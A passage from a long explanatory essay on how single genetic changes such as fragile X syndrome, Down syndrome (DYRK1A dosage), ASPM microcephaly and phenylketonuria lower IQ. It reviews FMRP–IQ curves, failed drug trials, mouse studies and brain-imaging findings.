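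A larger reservation about the curve is that FMRP was measured in skin, while IQ depends on the brain. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if levels in the two tissues often differed, IQs would scatter more widely around the line where FMRP is low. They found no such increase, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence. The participants were also unusual. They came from families already involved in fragile X research, and those with normal repeats, some of them relatives of patients, had average IQs well above 100. The researchers pooled scores from several tests and did not take parents' IQs into account.

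The steep part of the curve is based on few people. Eight men had a full mutation and no sign of shorter repeats. Seven of them had between 0 and 15 percent of normal FMRP and IQs from 40 to 62, while the eighth had 21 percent and an IQ of 70.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless extended the curve to the general population and estimated that low FMRP could account for an IQ below 85 in 2 to 3 percent of people. They called this estimate highly provisional. It assumes that people with normal repeats but naturally low FMRP would follow the same curve, but none of the 33 participants with normal or slightly long repeats had FMRP levels nearly that low.

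### Why women and people with mosaicism are less affected

Early in a female embryo's development, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, largely at random, and the cells that descend from it keep the same one off. A woman with a full mutation on one X therefore has some cells that make FMRP and some that do not. Only about half of these women have clinical symptoms, and IQ tends to be higher in those whose normal gene is active in more cells.

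A man has only one X chromosome, but his cells can still differ from one another, which geneticists call mosaicism. Between 17 and 41 percent of males with a full mutation also have some cells in which the repeat is short enough for the gene to remain active. In other males, the repeat is long in every cell but methylated in only some. Males with either kind of mosaicism usually make some FMRP.

Pretto and colleagues examined 18 people with full mutations, 13 of them mosaic. The two men whose mutation was fully methylated in both blood and skin had IQs of 54 and 55. One mosaic man, with methylation in only 7 percent of his blood cells, had an IQ of 117. Across the group, people with less methylation had more FMRP and higher IQs, but the relationship was loose. A 15-year-old boy had the same percentage of methylation in his blood as the man with an IQ of 117, and his skin cells made about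 85 percent as much FMRP, but his IQ was 63.

Women with the syndrome don't fit Kim's curve well either. Schmitt, Will and colleagues (2023), in *A Paradigm Shifting View of Intellectual Disability*, measured FMRP in the blood of 29 girls and women at a fragile X centre in Cincinnati. On average, they had about two thirds as much as people without the disorder, which would put them near or on the flat part of the curve, but their average IQ was 69. Those with more FMRP tended to have higher IQs (r = 0.54).

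Selection probably explains part of the gap, because women with few difficulties are less likely to attend such a centre. The blood and skin tests may also not be interchangeable. The mixture of cells could matter too. The curve suggests that little would go wrong if every nerve cell had two thirds of the normal FMRP, but a brain in which a third of the cells have none may work much less well, even though its average is the same. Kim and colleagues had little chance of detecting this, since their sample included only one woman with a full mutation and two with mosaicism.

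### The spread of IQ within fragile X syndrome

Males with almost no FMRP still differ widely in ability, although floor effects conceal much of the difference in ordinary IQ scores. Schmitt and colleagues used Sansone and colleagues' method to correct for this in 51 males, and measured FMRP with a blood test sensitive enough to tell traces of it from none. Among the males as a whole, FMRP and IQ were weakly correlated, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.23).

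The males with the least FMRP had an average IQ of 25, which is 75 points below the general population's average. Their scores were close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 16 points, about the same as the general population's 15. The lowest score among all 51 males was −8.7, which makes sense only as a distance from the population average.

An average of 25 is far below the IQ of 54 at zero FMRP on Kim's line. Kim and colleagues did not correct for floor effects, because only one participant had the lowest possible IQ. But Sansone and colleagues showed that many subtests can be at the floor when the overall score is not, so IQ may fall more steeply at low FMRP than the published line shows. The two groups of patients may also have differed in severity.

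Schmitt and colleagues infer that the loss of FMRP moves the whole IQ distribution down, while other genes and circumstances account for the differences within it. This is plausible, because if the many small influences on intelligence still operate in people with fragile X syndrome, a large shared deficit would shift the distribution without narrowing it. Several other genetic syndromes, including Williams syndrome and Prader-Willi syndrome, show similar shifts. On this view, a man with fragile X syndrome and an IQ of 40 has done comparatively well in the ordinary variation among people, but the lack of one protein has lowered his score by far more than that variation usually does.

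The study does not test this explanation directly. It is a preprint that used a two-subtest short form of the Stanford-Binet, and random error in so short a test adds to the spread of scores. The number of males with the least FMRP is 25 in the text but 37 in a figure. Either number is too few to reliably distinguish a moderately skewed distribution from a normal one.

Comparing patients with their parents is a better test of whether the rest of the genome matters. In an earlier study by Dyer-Friedman and colleagues (2002), girls with a full mutation scored higher if their parents had higher IQs. In boys, parents' IQ correlated only with particular abilities, such as processing speed, and not with overall IQ. Floor effects may have hidden a broader link, since the study predates Sansone and colleagues' method. Both girls and boys from more stimulating homes showed better cognitive development,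 though parents who provide such homes may also pass on different genes. The evidence that background genes matter is fairly good for females but still weak for males.

### From mice to clinical trials

Novartis tested the metabotropic glutamate receptor theory by giving people mavoglurant, a drug that blocks mGluR5. A first trial in 30 men, published in 2011, found no overall benefit, but seven men whose FMR1 gene was fully methylated appeared to improve. Two larger trials, with more than 300 adults and adolescents in total, then analysed patients with a fully methylated gene separately. The drug did no better than placebo in either age group, whether or not the gene was fully methylated, and Novartis ended the programme in 2014. A later trial combined mavoglurant with intensive language teaching in young children, on the theory that a younger brain might respond better, but it also found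 no advantage over placebo.

Arbaclofen was supposed to reduce signalling through the same receptor indirectly, by making nerve cells release less glutamate. An early trial did not show that it reduced irritability, the main outcome, but a later analysis suggested that patients avoided other people less while taking it. Social avoidance then became the main outcome in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval, and neither found a benefit. Some secondary measures improved in the younger children on the highest dose.

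*Advances in Fragile X Syndrome Therapeutics* (Meglio, 2026) describes a similar sequence for ZYN002, a cannabidiol gel for behavioural symptoms. A trial with 212 children and adolescents missed its main goal, but those with at least 90 percent methylation became less socially avoidant. The next trial enrolled patients with complete methylation and also failed. The company announced the result in September 2025 and blamed an unexpectedly strong placebo response. With all three drugs, researchers saw a promising result in a subgroup or secondary measure but could not repeat it when they made it the main question of a new trial.

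Zatolmilast at first seemed to have better evidence. People with fragile X syndrome have low levels of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells, and the drug partly blocks PDE4D, an enzyme that breaks cyclic AMP down. In a phase 2 trial, 30 adult men took the drug and a placebo in separate 12-week periods. Tetra Therapeutics, the drug's developer, reported better scores on language-related cognitive tests, and caregivers reported better language and daily functioning. FRAXA, a foundation that funds fragile X research, called this the "first unequivocally positive" phase 2 trial in the disorder and pointed out that the result did not depend on selecting a subset of patients afterwards.

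The two larger trials that followed enrolled 334 people. In May 2026 Shionogi (2026), Tetra's parent company, announced that both had failed. Adults aged 18 to 45 who took the drug did not improve significantly more than those on placebo on the main outcome, a set of cognitive tests that measures vocabulary and reading. Their caregivers did report significantly better language and daily functioning. But in the trial with participants aged 9 to 17, caregiver ratings of this kind were the main outcome, and the drug had no significant effect on them. According to Meglio and some other reports, the cognitive tests were the main outcome in both trials, but Shionogi's letter lists them as the main outcome only for the adults. The trial in younger patients therefore directly tested the one encouraging result in adults and did not confirm it. An effect confined to adults remains possible. Shionogi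 is continuing its long-term study of patients who want to stay on the drug and has promised an update in the second half of 2026.

Other companies are testing drugs with different targets. Spinogenix (2026) gave ten men a single dose of SPG601, which increases the activity of certain potassium channels, and a placebo at another time. On the drug, the men had less of the excessive fast brain activity typical of the syndrome and did better on an attention test. A single dose in ten people can't show whether the benefit lasts. In April the company announced a trial that will begin with up to 48 men treated for 28 days.

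Mouse results are still a common reason to start human trials. Enthorin Therapeutics reports that MRM-3379, which blocks the same enzyme as zatolmilast, improved cognition in knockout mice. Mirum Pharmaceuticals is testing MRM-3379 in males with fragile X syndrome and expects results in 2027. In October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Anavex to test blarcamesine in about 60 men, after the drug had made brain activity in knockout mice more normal (Anavex, 2026). The agency has not yet approved any treatment for fragile X syndrome.

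### What the failed trials can and cannot show

So far, correcting an abnormality in knockout mice has been a poor guide to whether a drug will help people. The failed trials weaken the claim that excessive signalling through mGluR5 is the main cause of the human disability, but they do not refute the theory in mice. The trials might have failed, for example, because blocking the receptor has too weak an effect at doses people can tolerate, or because the human brain adapts to the drug. Most of the early trials also used behaviour as their main outcome, so they were not strong tests of any effect on intelligence.

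The mouse experiments measure seizures, synapses and simple forms of learning, which are not close substitutes for language or reasoning. Laboratory mice are also nearly identical genetically and live in the same conditions, so a small benefit is easier to detect in them than in patients who differ as much as Schmitt's did. Most human trials have lasted only a few months, with participants whose brains had developed for years without FMRP. Treatment may have to start early, as in PKU, although the trial of mavoglurant in young children did not support this.

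None of these drugs restores FMRP, so restoring it might still help even though they failed. Knockout mice given working copies of the FMR1 gene have fewer seizures and behave more normally, and researchers are trying to reactivate the silenced gene in human cells. Kim and colleagues suggest that even a modest increase in FMRP could help, because their curve is steepest where people have the least. But the curve compares different people, most of whom have had their current level of FMRP since before birth, so it doesn't show how much an adult would gain if a treatment raised their level from near zero to a third of normal.

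## Down syndrome: an extra copy of chromosome 21

People with Down syndrome have a third copy of chromosome 21. The genes on it are normally all intact, so the change is in the number of copies, whereas people with phenylketonuria or fragile X syndrome lack a working protein. *Duplication-based genetic dissection of the Down syndrome critical region* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency of Down syndrome in the United States at about 1 in 691 live births.

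### How the third copy arises

In about 95 percent of people with Down syndrome, two copies of chromosome 21 failed to separate, usually while the egg was forming. The egg then carried two copies, and the sperm added a third. Human eggs begin this division before the mother is born and finish it decades later. In the meantime, the proteins that hold paired chromosomes together deteriorate, which probably explains why the risk rises steeply with the mother's age, to about 1 in 100 births at 40. In most of the remaining cases, the extra copy is joined to another chromosome. In 1 or 2 percent of all cases, only some of the person's cells have the extra copy.

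Up to three quarters of the fetuses with Down syndrome that doctors identify in the first trimester do not survive to term (Roper and Reeves, 2006, *Understanding the Basis for Down Syndrome Phenotypes*). A third copy of most other chromosomes is nearly always fatal before birth. Chromosome 21 is probably an exception because it has so few genes. It has 235 that code for proteins, a little over 1 percent of the human total (Plećaš, Gough and colleagues, 2026, *DYRK1A*).

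In *Variegated overexpression of chromosome 21 genes reveals molecular and immune subtypes*, Donovan, Eduthan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a third copy of a gene raises its activity by the expected 50%. They examined blood from 304 people with Down syndrome and 96 without it, and detected activity from 168 of the chromosome's genes, 126 of which code for proteins. In people with Down syndrome, 151 of the 168 genes were significantly more active, and the average increase was 1.51-fold.

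People vary widely around this average. For each of the protein-coding genes, some participants with Down syndrome had levels close to or below the ordinary average, and someone with a very high level of one product could have a low level of another. The extra chromosome also disturbs genes elsewhere. About 10,000 genes, nearly two thirds of those active in blood, were either more active or less active than normal. However, blood may be a poor guide to the developing brain. Duchon and Herault (2016), in *DYRK1A, a Dosage-Sensitive Gene Involved in Neurodevelopmental Disorders, Is a Target*, report that the share of tripled genes with the expected increase has ranged from 29 to 62 percent, depending partly on the type of cell.

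### IQ and how it changes with age

People with Down syndrome have an average IQ of around 50, according to West, Lindberg and colleagues (2026) in *Leucettinib-21 decreases dosage effects of DYRK1A in human trisomy 21*. The review *Distinct neuroanatomical and neuropsychological features of Down syndrome* gives a range of 25 to 70 and mentions a few reports of children with IQs in the average range. *Development of Down Syndrome Research Over the Last Decades* places most people between severe and mild disability. Floor effects make the lower end of this range uncertain, as they do in fragile X syndrome.

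Children with Down syndrome tend to have higher IQs than adults with the condition. IQ compares people with others of the same age, so the lower adult scores don't necessarily mean that people with Down syndrome lose abilities as they grow up. Suppose a child performs like a typical two-and-a-half-year-old at age four, and like a typical five-year-old at age ten. On the old mental-age formula, the child's IQ has fallen from about 63 to 50, although the child has learned a great deal.

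Some abilities do decline in adulthood. One study in the first review tested people with the Stanford-Binet from childhood to early adulthood. Their vocabulary, comprehension, number skills and short-term memory declined after about age 20, but their ability to analyse visual patterns did not. Later in life, Alzheimer's disease may become the main influence on IQ. People with Down syndrome often develop the disease early. Chromosome 21 carries the gene for the amyloid precursor protein, from which the brain makes the amyloid that accumulates in Alzheimer's. An older adult's score may therefore reflect damage from both development and degeneration.

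The review also reports that the genetic and environmental factors that affect other children's IQs affect these children too. If so, their scores should correlate with their parents' abilities, as Schmitt and colleagues' account of a shifted distribution in fragile X syndrome would predict. There is little direct evidence for this. In 2018 David Evans and Mirko Uljarević reported, from a few dozen families, that children with Down syndrome had higher IQs if their parents had more education. But education is only a rough indicator of ability, and educated parents may also provide a more stimulating home. *Parental Education Predicts Longitudinal IQ Trajectories in 22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome* reports a similar pattern in another chromosomal condition. Affected people whose mothers had less education had lower verbal IQs, which the paper attributes to both inheritance and environment.

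### People with a third copy of only part of the chromosome

Most people with Down syndrome have three copies of the whole chromosome, so comparing them with everyone else cannot show which genes lower their intelligence. A few people have a third copy of only one segment. Geneticists in the 1990s compared these people and defined a "Down syndrome critical region" towards the far end of the chromosome's long arm. Duchon and Herault count 33 genes in it.

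Pelleri, Locatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Partial trisomy 21 with or without highly restricted Down syndrome critical region*, defend a much smaller region of about 34,000 DNA letters. Their group had already mapped 132 cases of partial trisomy, and this paper discussed four more. Everyone diagnosed with Down syndrome had three copies of the region, while everyone without the diagnosis had two. The region contains no known protein-coding gene, so it is unclear how an extra copy could cause the syndrome.

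The new cases included a two-year-old girl with Down syndrome who had a third copy of nearly the whole long arm, including the critical stretch. A nine-year-old girl had a third copy of 7.1 million letters nearer the tip, outside the critical stretch. She had none of the typical features of Down syndrome but had an intellectual disability. She was also missing 2.1 million letters of chromosome 20, so her case does not prove that genes outside the critical stretch caused her disability.

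Pelleri and colleagues mapped the diagnosis of Down syndrome, which doctors make largely from physical features, not IQ. A segment could be necessary for recognisable Down syndrome without being the only part of the chromosome that lowers intelligence. The perfect match also depends on the researchers' decision to leave out fetuses, people with the duplication in only some of their cells, and cases with unclear descriptions. These exclusions are sensible but leave fewer chances to find an exception. *Down syndrome phenotype in a boy with a mosaic microduplication* describes a boy of five and a half who would not have qualified, because only some of his cells had the duplication. His case still supports the idea of a critical region, because he had distinctive features of Down syndrome and the duplication was confined to that part of the chromosome.

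In *A de novo 2.78-Mb duplication on chromosome 21q22.11 implicates candidate genes*, Weisfeld-Adams, Tkachuk and colleagues (2016) argue that cases of partial trisomy have refuted the idea that one region causes all the characteristic features. Their patient, a child with intellectual disability, had a duplication closer to the middle of the chromosome. Both sides could be right if one segment determines whether a doctor recognises Down syndrome and several others contribute to the disability.

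Some segments of chromosome 21 matter less than others. *A prenatal diagnosis case of partial duplication 21q21.1-q21.2 with normal phenotype* (Jin, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a pregnant woman who had a third copy of about six million DNA letters elsewhere on the chromosome and had passed it on to her fetus. Jin and colleagues concluded that the extra copy had no clinical consequences.

### Mice with chosen segments in triplicate

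Informative patients are so rare that most of the search for genes has moved to mice. The mouse counterparts of chromosome 21 genes lie on three chromosomes. Researchers can give a mouse a third copy of a chosen segment and see whether its memory suffers. They can also start with a mouse that has three copies of a large segment, reduce part of it to two copies, and see whether the mouse's memory improves.

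Jiang and colleagues used the first method on the critical region. They divided it into two parts and bred mice with a third copy of each. They also bred mice with a third copy of only two neighbouring genes, *Dyrk1a* and *Kcnj6*, which many researchers suspect of a major role in the disability. (Names of mouse genes have only an initial capital.)

One test used a T-shaped maze. Mice normally alternate between its left and right arms, which requires them to remember where they went last. In the other test, mice were shocked in a chamber and put back in it a day later. A mouse that remembers the shock freezes. Each group had 11 to 18 mice. The last row of the table comes from earlier work by other researchers.

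| Segment in triplicate | Genes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the critical region | 15, including *Dyrk1a* and *Kcnj6* | No significant deficit in either test |
| Second part of the critical region | 18 | No significant deficit in either test |
| *Dyrk1a* and *Kcnj6* only | 2 | Worse in both tests |
| Most of the critical region | Most of both parts | Worse in the maze |

An extra copy of two genes impaired memory, but an extra copy of a segment containing those two genes and 13 others did not. Jiang and colleagues infer that something among the 13 masks the harm, and that genes in the second part of the region undo this masking. In their earlier experiments on mice with three copies of a much larger segment, returning either *Dyrk1a* or *Kcnj6* to two copies partly restored memory, but returning both did not help.

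The masking theory needs more evidence. A significant deficit in one small group and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the two kinds of mice differ, and the table compares the mutants only with ordinary mice, not with each other. If later experiments confirm the interactions, it will be wrong to treat the disability as the sum of separate losses from each gene. Whether a drug that corrected one gene's product helped might then depend on all the other products.

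### What DYRK1A does

DYRK1A has the strongest evidence of any single gene on chromosome 21 for a role in the disability. It encodes a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. A phosphate group can activate a protein, disable it or mark it for destruction, so one kinase can influence many processes. Atas-Ozcan, Brault and colleagues (2021), in *Dyrk1a from Gene Function in Development and Physiology to Dosage Correction*, cite a database listing 419 proteins that interact with this kinase.

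In the embryo, DYRK1A helps determine when progenitor cells stop dividing and become neurons. A progenitor needs enough of the protein cyclin D1 to start copying its DNA for another division. DYRK1A attaches a phosphate to cyclin D1, and the cell then removes cyclin D1 from the nucleus and breaks it down. DYRK1A also stabilises p27, a protein that blocks division. Both actions push the cell to stop dividing and mature.

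Progenitors with too much DYRK1A stay longer in the phase before DNA copying, and some mature too early. A progenitor that stops dividing one round early produces fewer descendants. Mouse embryos with an extra *Dyrk1a* gene have less cyclin D1 in the nuclei of their progenitors, a longer cell cycle and an altered mix of young neurons. In Ts65Dn mice, a widely used model of Down syndrome, returning *Dyrk1a* to two copies restored both cyclin D1 and neuron development.

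DYRK1A stays active after neurons have formed. In mice its level peaks around birth, when neurons grow the branches that receive signals, and it acts on the internal scaffolding that shapes those branches. Neurons in mouse models and in people with Down syndrome have fewer branches and fewer dendritic spines. At the synapse, the kinase regulates how a neuron recycles the membrane of the sacs that release neurotransmitter, and it also alters a glutamate receptor important for memory.

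Some of the harm seems to come from this continuing activity and not only from faulty development. Duchon and Herault describe an experiment in which researchers injected adult Ts65Dn mice with a virus that reduced *Dyrk1a* activity in the hippocampus. The mice did better on memory tests, and their synapses again strengthened normally after repeated stimulation. However, Ts65Dn mice are an imperfect model because they also have a third copy of about 60 genes that have no counterpart on human chromosome 21, which researchers did not recognise at first.

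DYRK1A cannot explain everything about Down syndrome. Mice with only this gene in excess have enlarged brains, whereas people with Down syndrome have somewhat smaller brains than average.

### Too little DYRK1A

People with only one working copy of DYRK1A have a different condition, DYRK1A syndrome, which is a case of haploinsufficiency. It usually involves an unusually small head, moderate to severe intellectual disability, very limited speech and often autism and seizures. In the first two known patients, a rearranged chromosome had broken the gene. Researchers then screened 3,009 people with intellectual disability and found a de novo deletion that removed the end of the gene. West and colleagues now count the syndrome among the most common single-gene forms of intellectual disability.

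Mice with one copy of *Dyrk1a* also have small brains and poor memory, and mice with none die before birth. In people, losing one copy tends to cause a more severe disability than Down syndrome, even though people with Down syndrome have a third copy of this gene and of more than 200 others.

It is not obvious why too much and too little of the same protein should both impair the brain. Duchon and Herault illustrate one general possibility, in which a protein has to hold two partners together. Suppose a cell has 100 molecules of each partner and *b* molecules of the connecting protein, and that every partner binds at random to a free place. If *b* is 100 or less, every connector finds both partners and the cell has *b* complete groups. If *b* is more than 100, some connectors hold only one partner or none. The chance that a connector holds a given partner is 100/*b*, so

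complete groups = *b* × (100/*b*)² = 10,000/*b*

| Copies of the connector's gene | Connector molecules | Complete groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 67 |

The cell forms the fewest complete groups with one copy, but three copies also reduce the number by a third, even though no molecule is defective. This is only an illustration, and nobody has established that DYRK1A causes damage this way. A simpler explanation is that brain development depends on timing. Progenitor cells that mature too early or divide for too long can disrupt the order in which the brain produces its neurons.

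Experiments with human cells support the idea that both too much and too little DYRK1A can be harmful. Plećaš and colleagues report that in stem cells from people with Down syndrome, having three copies of DYRK1A was associated with more DNA damage, and drugs that inhibit the kinase reduced that damage. But when researchers reduced the number of copies to one in cells with a partial trisomy, the clumps of brain tissue that grew from them were abnormally small. The correct dose lies between the two, so more of a useful protein does not always make a better brain. A drug would therefore have a narrow target. If kinase activity is 1.5 times normal, cutting it by one third restores it to normal, but cutting it by two thirds leaves it as low as in a person with a single copy.

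### Drugs that inhibit DYRK1A

Epigallocatechin gallate (EGCG), the main active compound in green tea extract, was the first DYRK1A inhibitor that researchers tested at length in people. Some groups reported that it improved memory in mice, but seven weeks of treatment in Ts65Dn mice did not correct their failure to learn the position of a hidden platform in a water maze. EGCG also inhibits at least two other proteins at much lower concentrations than it needs to inhibit DYRK1A, so any benefit might come from its effect on one of them (Nguyen, Duchon and colleagues, 2018, *Correction of cognitive deficits in mouse models of Down syndrome*).

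In a trial in Barcelona, 84 people with Down syndrome aged 16 to 34 received 12 months of cognitive training along with either EGCG (9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day) or a placebo. The EGCG group did significantly better on only two of the 15 cognitive tests, which measured visual recognition memory and self-control, and on one of the nine measures of everyday skills. With so many comparisons, one or two positive results could easily arise by chance. A later French and Spanish trial gave 73 children aged 6 to 12 either EGCG or a placebo for six months. It found EGCG safe but did not demonstrate a cognitive benefit.

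Chemists have since developed more selective inhibitors. Nguyen and colleagues gave one, called L41, to three kinds of mutant mice, including some with an extra copy of *Dyrk1a* alone and some with about 100 genes in triplicate. Ordinary mice spend more time sniffing a new object than one they saw the day before. The untreated mutants did not, but after 19 days on L41 all three kinds did. Some groups had as few as seven mice. L41 did not improve working memory or memory for places in the mice with only *Dyrk1a* in excess, although these should have been the easiest to treat if the kinase were the only cause of the impairment. A related compound that hardly inhibits the kinase had no benefit, but it was a weak control because ordinary mice that received it also failed the object test.

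Leucettinib-21 is a newer drug from the same chemical family, developed by the French company Perha Pharmaceuticals. It improved memory in mouse models at doses of 0.3 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, far less than the 20 milligrams per kilogram used for L41. West and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, tested it on human neural cells with three copies of chromosome 21. DYRK1A was about 1.5 times as active in the neural progenitors as in matched cells with two copies. The drug reduced this activity in proportion to the dose, and the highest dose cut it by more than 80 percent within an hour.

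That 80 percent fall is too much for a treatment, because it takes DYRK1A from 1.5 times normal to 0.3 times normal. At this dose, fewer progenitors reached the last stages of division. Before treatment, more of the trisomic progenitors were dividing, which complicates the standard account that excess DYRK1A slows division. The experiment shows that the drug reaches its target in human cells, but not that these cells then develop or function better.

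In June 2026, West and colleagues described Leucettinib-21 as still in phase 1. The trial tests the drug's safety, first in healthy volunteers and then in small groups of people with Down syndrome or Alzheimer's disease, so it is not designed to show whether the drug improves intelligence.

### Other drugs and a hormone treatment

Other research targets GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter. Ts65Dn mice have too much inhibition in the hippocampus, which makes it harder for synapses to strengthen during learning. In 2007, Stanford researchers reported that giving these mice low doses of drugs that block GABA receptors for two weeks improved their memory for months. Such drugs can cause seizures, so Roche developed basmisanil, which reduces the activity of only one type of GABA receptor, common in the hippocampus.

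Roche tested basmisanil in 170 people with Down syndrome aged 12 to 30, who took one of two doses or a placebo for 26 weeks. The drug was safe, but it did not improve cognition or daily functioning more than the placebo, and Roche stopped the programme in 2016. The theory about mice may still be correct. Plećaš and colleagues cite work in another mouse model that traces excess inhibition in the hippocampus to three genes, including *Dyrk1a*. It is still uncertain whether people with Down syndrome have the same excess, and whether reducing it after childhood can help.

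Memantine, an Alzheimer's drug that acts on glutamate receptors, followed a similar course. *Charting the future*, a review of research on Down syndrome, mentions an early trial with 42 adults. A later 16-week trial of 160 adolescents and young adults found no significant benefit on its main measure, a test of verbal memory. According to the review, most drug trials in Down syndrome are in phase 2 or have stopped there.

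A hormone treatment has had more encouraging results, but in very few people. Gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) controls the reproductive system, and the brain releases it in regular pulses. A team from Lille and Lausanne found that Ts65Dn mice gradually lose the neurons that make GnRH, and that restoring the pulses improved their memory. In 2022 the team reported on seven men with Down syndrome who wore a pump that delivered a dose of GnRH every two hours for six months. Six of the seven did better on cognitive tests after the treatment, and brain scans showed changes in the connections between regions.

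The pilot had no placebo group, and both the men and the researchers knew the men were receiving the treatment. The men also took the tests twice, so practice and expectation could account for some or all of the improvement. The team planned a larger placebo-controlled trial to test whether the treatment was responsible.

### Silencing or removing the extra chromosome

Each of these drugs corrects at most one imbalance, while turning off the extra chromosome would correct them all. Female cells shut down one of their X chromosomes with a gene called XIST, whose RNA coats the chromosome. In 2013 Jeanne Lawrence and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts inserted XIST into one of the three copies of chromosome 21 in stem cells from a man with Down syndrome. The RNA coated that copy and silenced most of its genes. Neural progenitors grown from the treated cells multiplied faster and organised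 themselves sooner than those from untreated cells.

Other researchers have removed the extra chromosome altogether. In 2025 a group at Mie University in Japan used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut one of the three copies in many places while leaving the other two alone. Cells often lose a chromosome with that many breaks. When the group also temporarily suppressed DNA repair, up to about 30 percent of the cells lost the extra copy.

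Both methods worked in cells in a dish, where researchers can keep the successes and discard the rest. In a person, the editing machinery would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells and target the same copy of the chromosome every time, since a cell that lost one copy too many would have too little of every product of that chromosome's genes. Treatment after birth would also come too late for the neurons that progenitors failed to produce in the womb, though it might still reduce any harm that excess proteins continue to do at synapses.

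## Whether a small genetic change is a small change in the brain

Premise 3 of the narrow-range argument likens the genetic differences between people to "engine tweaks". The comparison assumes that a small change in DNA leaves the brain almost unchanged. Brain scans and autopsies can test this assumption. People who have lost a large part of the brain and kept more ability than one might expect are a useful opposite case.

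### How development multiplies a change

Genes control how brain cells divide, move and connect. Billions of cells follow the same instructions, so a change to one instruction can take effect billions of times. DNA cannot specify each connection separately, because the genome has about three billion letters, while an adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion synapses.

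Small errors in cell division compound quickly. Neurons come from progenitor cells, which first multiply by dividing in two, so one progenitor becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells after ten rounds. If 7 percent of the progenitors drop out before each round, each round multiplies their number by only 2 × 0.93 = 1.86, and ten rounds produce 1.86¹⁰ ≈ 496 cells, about half as many. Real progenitors follow a more complicated schedule, but genes such as DYRK1A do affect when they stop dividing.

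Other genes have wide effects because they regulate many more genes. One is MECP2, the gene behind Rett syndrome. In 2008 Maria Chahrour, Huda Zoghbi and colleagues examined the hypothalamus of mice that either lacked the MECP2 protein or had too much of it. In both kinds of mice, thousands of other genes were more or less active than normal.

### ASPM microcephaly

The most extreme physical result of a tiny genetic change may be primary microcephaly, in which the brain grows too slowly before birth. Affected people have a head circumference more than three standard deviations below average. The most common cause is the loss of both working copies of the ASPM gene. Its protein is part of the spindle, the structure that pulls chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Work in ferrets suggests that ASPM also helps neural progenitor cells stay attached to the surface where they multiply, according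 to *Large Phenotypic Variation of Individuals from a Family*.

The review *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)* reports that the known ASPM variants cut the protein short, and that the position of the cut has no clear effect on severity. A single changed letter in each copy of the gene can be enough to cause the condition.

In *The molecular landscape of ASPM mutations in primary microcephaly*, Nicholas, Swanson and colleagues (2008) described the resulting brain as small but structurally normal. Later scans show that its proportions also differ from normal. According to *Genetic Primary Microcephalies*, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about half its normal volume, and its surface area is reduced even more. The cerebellum and brainstem are less reduced, and the hippocampus is nearly normal size. Adults with the condition are usually of ordinary height.

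The effect on ability is large but variable. *Whole Exome Sequencing Identifies Three Novel Mutations in the ASPM Gene* describes the intellectual disability in microcephaly as mild to severe, which corresponds to IQs from just under 70 to below 40. It also mentions a few people with minor microcephaly and ordinary ability. Even relatives with the same ASPM variant can differ widely. Some people with about half the usual volume of cortex therefore have a mild disability, less severe than that of many people with much larger brains.

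### Brain differences in Down syndrome, fragile X syndrome and phenylketonuria

In Down syndrome, total brain volume is about 20 percent below normal, and the reduction is already visible in fetuses of four to five months (*Neuroimaging assessment in Down syndrome*). *Distinct neuroanatomical and neuropsychological features of Down syndrome* reports a disproportionately small cerebellum in adults, while structures deep in the brain tend to have normal volume.

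The smaller brain volume in Down syndrome probably explains little of the disability. Among adults of the same sex, one standard deviation in brain volume is about 8 to 10 percent, so a 20 percent reduction is 2 to 2.5 standard deviations. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined many studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. That correlation would predict a loss of 7 to 9 IQ points (2 × 0.24 × 15 ≈ 7, and 2.5 × 0.24 × 15 = 9), but people with Down syndrome score about 50 points below average. A correlation from the general population may not extend to a chromosomal disorder, but the gap between the predicted and actual scores is very wide.

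Differences in how the brain is organised may matter more. *High resolution structural and functional MRI of the hippocampus in young adults* compared 34 people with Down syndrome with 27 controls. In Down syndrome, parts of the hippocampus were smaller, and hippocampal activity was less closely coordinated with activity in other regions, mainly in the frontal lobes. The cortex was also thicker on average, so the brain differed in more than size.

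The brains of people with fragile X syndrome look almost intact at autopsy, according to *Input transformation by dendritic spines of pyramidal neurons*. On MRI scans they are somewhat larger than average, although the middle part of the cerebellum is small. The best-known abnormality is microscopic. *Fragile X Syndrome* reports that autopsies of affected males found unusually long dendritic spines in the temporal cortex, and fewer spines with the short or mushroom-like shapes typical of mature ones.

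It is uncertain whether there are also too many spines. *Combined DiI and Antibody Labeling Reveals Complex Dysgenesis of Hippocampal Dendritic Spines* found a higher spine density than normal in the hippocampus of young knockout mice. But *Super resolution microscopy is poised to reveal new insights* describes a study that used a sharper imaging method and found about normal density, with the spines differing only in fine details such as neck length. On this evidence, the change at each synapse may be slight, but it affects so many synapses that it could still add up to a large physical difference.

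In phenylketonuria, the brain is nearly normal at birth, but without early treatment it can change extensively. *Engineering Organoids for in vitro Modeling of Phenylketonuria* lists what can happen in people diagnosed late or never treated. The brain forms too little myelin, especially in the pathways that normally acquire it last, and white matter may keep degenerating in adulthood. Development of the cortex slows or stops, and high phenylalanine also reduces the branching of neurons and the density of synapses.

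Early treatment prevents most of the loss of IQ but not every physical difference. *Compromised white matter is related to lower cognitive performance in adults* compared 30 early-treated adults with 54 controls, using scans that track how water moves through white matter. The patients differed from the controls across much of the brain. In the optic radiation, a pathway for visual signals, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower reading than a randomly chosen control 83 to 89 percent of the time. Poorer readings were associated with poorer cognitive performance, but a clear difference on a scan can evidently accompany a small difference in general intelligence.

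### Life with one working hemisphere

In a hemispherectomy, usually done in childhood, surgeons remove a whole cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. In a hemispherotomy, a more recent variant, they leave most of the hemisphere in place but cut its connections. Either way, the patient has some paralysis on the opposite side of the body, but the effect on thinking is often smaller than one would expect from the loss of half the cerebrum.

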